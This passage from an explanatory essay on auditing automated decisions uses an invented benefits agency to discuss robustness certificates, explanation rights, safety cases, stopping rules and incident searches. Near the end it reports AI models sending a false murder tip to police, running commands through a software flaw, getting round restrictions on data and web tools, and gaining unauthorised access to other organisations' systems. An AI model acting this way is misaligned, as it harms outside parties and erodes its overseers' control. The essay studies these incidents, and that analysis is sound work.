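|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword | The wording or the order of the options | Ask which would be worse, a call or a letter | No warrant |
| Narrow | The case becomes more specific | Claimants who work nights | Conditional |
| Widen | The case becomes broader, or shifts to a related one | All claimants, or pensioners | Basic |

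A recommendation that passes all four tests is graded strong, the top grade. A single reversal fails a test, and doing well on a later test can't make up for failing an earlier one. When the tester asks which option would be worse, the model should name the other option, because its preference hasn't changed.

The caseworker can use each grade to decide what to find out next. If the advice has no warrant, she needs another basis for choosing between a call and a letter. If the grade is conditional because the model prefers a letter for people who work nights, she needs to know whether this claimant does. A basic grade means the advice holds for cases like this one, but she shouldn't apply it to pensioners. Vardi and Sedoc don't regard every reversal as a fault, since a model may reasonably switch between two options that are about equally good.

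The certificate was tested on 140 questions. For the first 100, which covered 22 everyday and professional topics, another language model wrote the variations. Eighteen people then classified a sample of 24 variations as equally broad as the original question, narrower, broader or related. The majority's classification matched the intended type for 23 of them. Individual answers matched it 98% of the time for narrowed questions, 79% for rewordings and 72% for widened questions.

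The researchers had no correct answers to compare with the grades on these 100 questions, so they used agreement among people. About 21 people answered each question without seeing any model's choice. The argument is that people who imagine slightly different circumstances should still agree on a recommendation that has broad support. The last column below gives the correlation between grade and agreement, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

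| Model | No warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 | 0.59 |

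The correlation was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. It was somewhat weaker, between 0.28 and 0.44, when a different model wrote the variations. Using the widening test to separate basic from strong grades did not significantly improve the prediction of human agreement for any model, but few recommendations were graded basic, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

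Agreement with an answer is an imperfect measure of how well the answer is supported. When people were asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, they split about 14 to 8. That split reflects what they knew more than the strength of the case against coal.

The other 40 questions provide a more direct test. They came in ten sets of four, and in each set experts had written or checked one question for each grade. Average grades followed the experts' order for all six models tested, though for GPT-4.1 nano the trend could have been chance. The grade on the model's certificate exactly matched the experts' on 30% of questions for GPT-4.1 nano, the lowest rate, and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest. Giving every question the same grade would have matched 25%. Within each family the more capable models did better, and newer models may improve on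 these results.

Certificates also revealed unstable answers that the models' stated confidence did not. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both claimed 100% confidence when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but they changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

### A stable answer can be wrong

The certificate measures how a model behaves, and a model can be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn a strong grade for every recommendation. If the agency's model had learned from old case notes to treat people with irregular hours as dishonest, it might recommend the harsher option however the caseworker phrased the question, and asking again would only reproduce the prejudice.

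The results on the expert questions are somewhat reassuring. Where the experts had identified a better option, every recommendation graded above "no warrant" agreed with them. But that result covers only 30 questions, none of which involved a hidden prejudice of this sort. Before using certificates, an agency could test the model on questions where the agency's own experts know that the answer should change, and reject the model if its answer never does.

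A certificate can also miss reversals because it samples few variations. The researchers used eight narrower versions of each question. If one in ten reasonable versions would reverse the recommendation, there is a 43% chance that all eight would miss it. Someone who knows benefits work could choose better versions than a general-purpose model, and the woman might suggest one that nobody at the agency had considered. Vardi and Sedoc say the certificate alone shouldn't determine whether to act, since a grade good enough for a reversible choice may be too weak for a serious one.

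### The Houston teachers

Courts have had to decide what people can demand when a score counts against them. From 2011 to 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their students' test score growth with the state average. The district's board defined ineffectiveness by these scores, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept the method secret even from the district. Nine teachers and their union sued.

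In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' main claim go forward. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles a public teacher facing dismissal to enough detail "to show any error that may exist". The teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their students, but they could not recalculate their scores. Their expert, who had seen far more of the code than a teacher could, could not recalculate them either. The district admitted that it never checked the scores. It also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because that would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's score.

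The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were destroyed. An appeal court held that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston court thought the teachers' case was in one way stronger, because a urine sample can be tested again but nobody outside SAS could verify a score. It did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It said that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone.

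The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe that an officer would feel free to ignore the score, given the district's official targets.

The court counted a score as accurate if properly working software had calculated it correctly from the right data. It considered separately whether the score measured good teaching, and the teachers lost on that question because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose, which allows governments to use "blunt tools". If the invented agency let the woman recalculate her 60 points, it would meet the Houston standard on accuracy, but the chance that she had been overpaid would still be about one in four.

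The court ruled before trial, and the case then settled without a final verdict (Education Week, 2017). According to the American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value given to her for each factor and the ranges that produced those values. The expert also thought she should receive a list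 of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula on its own is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. The credit-scoring firm in the case also had to explain why the result it gave a customer differed from the one her phone company had used.

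The words "actually applied" in the 2025 judgment matter for faithfulness, because an explanation of some other procedure would not satisfy the ruling. Leonelli argues, citing work from 2017, that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require faithfulness, but this is now too pessimistic about the GDPR. The Vienna court had also asked whether people must receive enough information to verify the explanation, warning that a firm could otherwise give false information. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not expressly grant such a right. When a firm claims that the material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see, so a judge may be able to check an explanation when the person cannot.

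This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It can still apply when a person is added at the end of the process. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the same court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. If the invented agency were in the EU and its caseworkers approved nearly every flag, a claimant could make a similar argument.

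Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes the final choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The text does not require the explanation to be faithful or checkable. BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. BEUC is a consumer group that lobbied for the article, so this is a view of how the law should work, and a deployer may read the law more narrowly.

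It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, with no exception listed for Article 86. But the rules that classify benefit screening and similar uses as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. A claimant can argue that the right already exists, and a deployer can answer that no such system counts as high-risk until then.

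None of these three rules requires the agency to show that a flag is probably right. The Houston ruling is the strictest about checking, the GDPR judgment comes closest to requiring faithful reasons, and Article 86 is the least specific about both. A person contesting a decision should therefore ask for evidence about their own case as well as an explanation.

### What to ask for, in order

The woman should start with requests that cost little and could end the dispute without an expert. She may not have a legal right to everything she asks for, but she can show the tribunal any refusal.

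1. Did an automated system flag her claim, what effect did the flag have, and who made the final decision?
2. What evidence is there of an overpayment, apart from the flag? If the agency has payslips, the argument is about the payslips. If it has only the flag, the odds are about three to one that her claim is sound.
3. Which facts about her did the system use? She should compare each one with her own papers, because a single wrong date could settle the matter.
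4. What reason did the system actually apply, and which changes to those facts would have prevented the flag? She should ask for all the single changes that would have done so, since the agency could otherwise choose the most convenient one.
5. Will the agency run her logged claim again on the same version of the software, first unchanged and then with any errors corrected? If a language model was involved, she should ask for several runs, and for some without the caseworker's note about "another overpayment".
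6. How often have flags on claims like hers been right, and when did the agency decide which claims count as similar?
7. If the agency says any of this is secret, will it show the material to the tribunal or a regulator in private? If nobody independent may check the score, she can cite the Houston ruling, which is not binding outside its own case, and ask the tribunal to decide her claim without it.

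## Deciding to rely, and knowing when to stop

The woman's appeal settles one claim, but the invented agency must still decide whether to keep using the system. So far it has matching hashes, an error rate with a wide margin of error, and disappointing results from a test of the caseworkers. Those results don't by themselves show whether it should. An assurance case combines them into a written argument. It states a claim, splits it into sub-claims that evidence can settle, explains why the evidence supports each one, and lists the remaining doubts.

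Engineers call an argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They argue that a safety case must explain how its evidence supports its claim, and criticise a published AI example that gave evidence but no such explanation for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A reader of such a case can see the test results but not why they should rule out the attack.

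### A short case for stopping payments

Suppose the agency wants to stop payment whenever the system flags a claim and a caseworker confirms the flag. The agency claims this will do more good than harm. It has judged that wrongly stopping a payment does as much harm as rightly stopping one does good, so its claim is true only if more than half of the confirmed flags are right.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Finding |
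|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor tested the software in use | The hashes match, and 300 logged claims got the same scores again | A substitute that handled very few claims could have escaped | Supported |
| The reference answers are right | Two caseworkers reviewed each test claim without seeing its score | Both trained at this agency | Supported |
| The system wrongly flags at most 5% of sound claims | 45 wrong flags on 980 sound claims (4.6%) | The true rate could be about 6.1% | Unsettled |
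| More than half of confirmed flags are right | Caseworkers cleared 60 of 200 planted sound claims and 10 of 100 overpaid ones | They might catch 36% of wrong flags, not 30% | False |

The planted claims imply that only 29.6% of confirmed flags are right. Even if caseworkers catch 36% of the wrong ones, the figure rises only to about 31%. The argument needs all four sub-claims, so good results on the others can't make up for this one.

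More testing could determine the false positive rate, but it would only measure the failure in the caseworkers' review more precisely. To fix that failure, the agency would have to change how caseworkers review flags, then plant fresh claims to test the new process.

A narrower use is more promising. If flags lead only to telephone calls, about one in 20 has to be right, and roughly one in five would be right even at a false positive rate of 6.1%. The case then no longer needs the sub-claim about confirmed flags. The agency could also stop payments only on very high scores. Suppose 500 of last year's flags had scores of 90 or more and 350 of those, or 70%, were right. That is well above half, but the agency found the cut-off by searching old results, so it should test the cut-off on this year's claims before stopping any payments.

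Relying on the system is not justified if the agency insists on stopping payments on every confirmed flag, or if the assessor never got enough access to test the sub-claims.

### Evidence that shares a source

Agencies often defend a system by counting favourable reports. Suppose an outside party thinks the system is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that a good system always gets a favourable report and a bad one gets one 30% of the time. One favourable report then raises the probability that the system is good from 50% to 77%, and three independent ones raise it to 97%.

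But suppose all three assessors used the same reference answers, and there is a 20% chance that those answers make a bad system look good. The rest of the 30% comes from bad luck in each assessor's own sample. Because faulty answers would mislead all three assessors, three favourable reports raise the probability only to 83%. A hundred more favourable reports based on the same answers would leave it at 83%, but a single one based on reference answers from another office's caseworkers would raise it to 94%.

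Shared sources can be hard to see. A brochure, a news article and a ministry's business case may all be based on the same test by the developer. The eight set-ups in Yorke's experiment also all used the same model. An assessor can check any two pieces of evidence for a shared source by asking what single mistake would invalidate both.

Doubts about different sub-claims also accumulate, so a conclusion can be doubtful even when each sub-claim is convincing. If a case needs four sub-claims, each 95% likely to be true, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

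### Who has to prove what

The agency should have to show that the evidence justifies relying on the system. It chose the system, holds the logs, and can fix the faults that testing uncovers. A claimant has no such access or control, and neither did the subpostmasters when courts presumed that Horizon worked. The objection is that proof takes time, and people may suffer while they wait for a useful system. For example, if a hospital spends two years validating a good sepsis alarm, patients go without it during that time.

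How much proof to demand therefore depends on what happens if the case is wrong. If a bad system would do *h* times as much harm as a good one would do good, relying on it is worthwhile only when the probability that it is good exceeds *h* / (1 + *h*). The three reports with shared reference answers give a probability of 83%, which is enough if *h* is below about 5, while three independent reports are enough if *h* is below about 37.

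Errors that are hard to reverse raise *h*, because the harm lasts. A needless phone call is over in 15 minutes. An agency can repay a stopped benefit, but it can't give a family back the flat they lost in the meantime. An agency that restores payments within two days of an objection makes its errors less harmful, so it needs less evidence to justify relying on the system. It also makes sense to start with the phone calls, since a year of them will show how often the flags are right and do little harm.

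British safety regulation sets a stricter test than weighing harm against benefit. Feakins and colleagues explain that, under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", an organisation may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose giving flagged claimants a month's notice would add £100 in overpayments to each of the 1,600 overpaid claims. The total would be £160,000, or about £33 for each of the 4,900 households the agency would otherwise cut off without warning. Few people would call £33 grossly disproportionate to a month's lost income.

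The principle is harder to apply to the most powerful AI systems. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear infinite. They think the principle eases this problem, but someone still has to decide how much expense is disproportionate when the possible loss has no limit.

### Whether a machine should have to beat people

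There is a strong case for holding a machine to no higher a standard than the people it replaces. If a system wrongly stops fewer payments than caseworkers would, delaying it until it is nearly perfect means more families lose money. By Waymo's count, its cars had about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. If a rule had kept the cars off the road until they had none, and people had driven that distance instead, there would have been about 55 more serious crashes. A tougher standard for machines can also protect existing practices that nobody has tested.

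Those who ask for more evidence can point out that software repeats its mistakes. If two caseworkers each wrongly flag 5% of sound claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both wrongly flag the same sound claim is 0.25%. If a points-based scoring program with the same error rate checks the claim twice, the chance that it wrongly flags it both times is still 5%. A person whom the software misjudges will therefore face the same mistake every year, even though a different caseworker might have judged them correctly.

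Software also reduces the work each decision takes, so agencies make more decisions. Suppose caseworkers have time to examine only 5,000 sound claims a year and wrongly flag 8% of them, burdening 400 households. A system that wrongly flags only 5% but examines all 98,000 sound claims burdens 4,900 households.

Both arguments are reasons to compare total harm instead of error rates, and to count repeated harm to the same people. Someone who holds machines to the same standard as people can accept that. If the system still does less harm than caseworkers by that measure, refusing it is hard to justify. It may still be reasonable to demand improvements, because a correction to software applies to every later claim, while an agency has to retrain its caseworkers one by one.

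### Safety cases in practice

Safety cases are routine in some dangerous industries. British regulations have required them for offshore installations since 1992, and Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in a particular diagram format. AI companies took up the idea much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

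*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early written argument of this kind. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

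A later report shows how an unexamined assumption can weaken such an argument. In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk from its models "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has since raised the February rating to "low", because the first assessment had not considered the platforms on which people give feedback on its models. Reviewers who check only the evidence for each sub-claim will not notice a sub-claim that nobody wrote down. Anthropic did publish the correction.

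OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, added safety cases to OpenAI's own process, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Because OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether to proceed, outsiders should treat the result as a developer's assurance, though one whose reasoning is set out for others to challenge.

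Critics say that people who must write a safety case will look for evidence that confirms the system is safe. The agency's managers, for example, could argue that review works by truthfully writing that 90% of caseworkers' overrides are correct, while leaving out that the same caseworkers let through 70% of the wrong flags. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

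Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly. In established industries, engineers list what could go wrong before they build anything, and keep revising the case until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not because it passed its final tests. They fault much of the work on AI for starting with a finished model and then arguing for its release. Their own proposal is an illustration, with no trial showing that developers who follow it have fewer accidents.

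One remedy is to hire someone to argue that the system is dangerous. Some researchers have proposed that regulators read this argument, called a "risk case", alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case was meant by its inventors to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected it. A more modest precaution is to write down, before each test, the result that would defeat the sub-claim. If the agency had written "fewer than 71% of wrong flags caught" beside the sub-claim about its caseworkers, the 90% figure could not have distracted anyone.

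### What can go out of date

An approval is based on the system, claimants and procedures of a particular period. Suppose the number of sound claims from people with irregular hours doubles from 8,000 to 16,000, while the total number of sound claims stays at 98,000. The system wrongly flags about 16% of these claims and 4% of the others, so its overall false positive rate rises from 5% to 6%. The higher rate breaks the agency's promise, even though nobody has changed the software.

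The software can change too, since a company that rents out a language model may replace it without changing its name. The agency's contract should require notice of every update, so that the agency can run 500 saved claims through the old and new versions. If 12 decisions change, a caseworker can read all 12 in a day or two. The developer may learn what the saved claims are, so the agency should replace some of them each time.

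Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest checking things that change slowly, such as management, at regular intervals, reviewing the system again after a major release or serious incident, and automatically monitoring whatever changes quickly. Kim and colleagues designed their assessment for use at several points in a system's life.

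Yorke proposes keeping a short record of the conditions of an approval. It would list the intended use, the version and settings tested, the cases left out, the person responsible, the properties nobody has tested, and the events that should trigger action. Nobody has tried this yet. The agency could add an expiry date, say 12 months after approval, so that the system doesn't stay in use just because everyone forgot about it.

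### A stopping rule with numbers

Managers who have bought a system, announced it and cut staff because of it will find reasons to continue when results worsen, so they should agree in advance on what will make them stop. Suppose the agency uses the system's flags only to prompt phone calls and has promised a false positive rate of about 5%. Each month the assessor has caseworkers review randomly drawn claims, without seeing the flags, until they have found 200 sound ones. The assessor then counts how many of those 200 the system flagged. If the false positive rate is 5%, the count will average 10.

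Random variation will sometimes produce a high count when nothing has changed, so the limit has to allow for 12 chances a year of a false alarm.

| Limit | False alarm in a given month, at 5% | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of noticing in the first month if the rate has doubled to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 4.4% | 42% | 86% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 3% | 53% |

Stopping at 16 would halt an unchanged system in about two years out of five, and managers would soon learn to ignore the rule. The agency could instead use both limits. At 16 the assessor looks for a cause, and at 20 the agency stops using the flags that day. The agency also stops if the sample is more than two weeks late, so that a manager can't avoid bad news by postponing the reviews.

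If the rate doubled, the chance of reaching 20 would be 78% within two months and 90% within three. On average, the system would wrongly flag about 760 more households than promised before the agency stopped it. If a flag only led to a phone call, those extra errors would take up about 190 hours of people's time. If a flag stopped payments, this check would be far too slow. With 800 sound claims a month and a limit of 59, the assessor would notice a doubled rate in the first month about 99% of the time, with no more false alarms than before.

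The agency also needs to keep a way of choosing which claims to check without the system. If it has dismissed the caseworkers who used to do this by hand, stopping the system means not checking claims at all, and the agency will be under strong pressure to ignore the stopping rule. It should restart the system only after it has found the cause of the failure, corrected it and confirmed that the system passes a test on new claims.

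Some events justify stopping at once, such as the system flagging even one terminally ill claimant whom the rules exempt. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies from leading AI companies also set conditions for halting development or deployment, though the companies wrote those conditions themselves and can revise them. EU law will add an outside duty for high-risk systems. Yorke notes that the AI Act requires deployers to suspend use under specified risk conditions.

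### Incidents that nobody has found yet

A rule that depends on incident reports works only if someone notices the incidents. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Any count of incidents known to the police would have left out the false tip for those 81 days.

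Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact. That qualification was prudent because its previous search had turned out to be incomplete.

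That search concerned Claude models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from members of Congress that Rep. Casar's office published. By 30 July it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which in August revealed a fourth incident, from January. The known total rose from zero to four in a few weeks because people had started looking.

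Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July scan, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude may also overlook some of the same things as the models it was checking.

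The agency will face this problem with complaints. Suppose 100 claimants a year receive a wrongful demand for money and 10 report it. The agency then opens a free telephone line, which raises the share who report to 40%, and corrects a fault, which halves the number of wrongful demands. The next year, 50 claimants receive a wrongful demand and 20 report it. A rule that stopped the system at 15 reports would now stop it because the agency had made reporting easier, even though the harm had halved. Random samples are a better basis for rules about how often something goes wrong.

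Comparing two separate searches can roughly estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose complaints reveal 40 wrongful demands, a random review of files reveals 50, and 10 appear in both. One in five of the cases found by the file review also appeared in complaints. If complaints reveal one in five of all wrongful demands, the 40 they revealed suggest a total of about 200, of which both searches missed about 120. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If the reviewers had mostly opened the files of people who complained, far more cases would appear in both, and the agency would wrongly conclude that it had found nearly everything.
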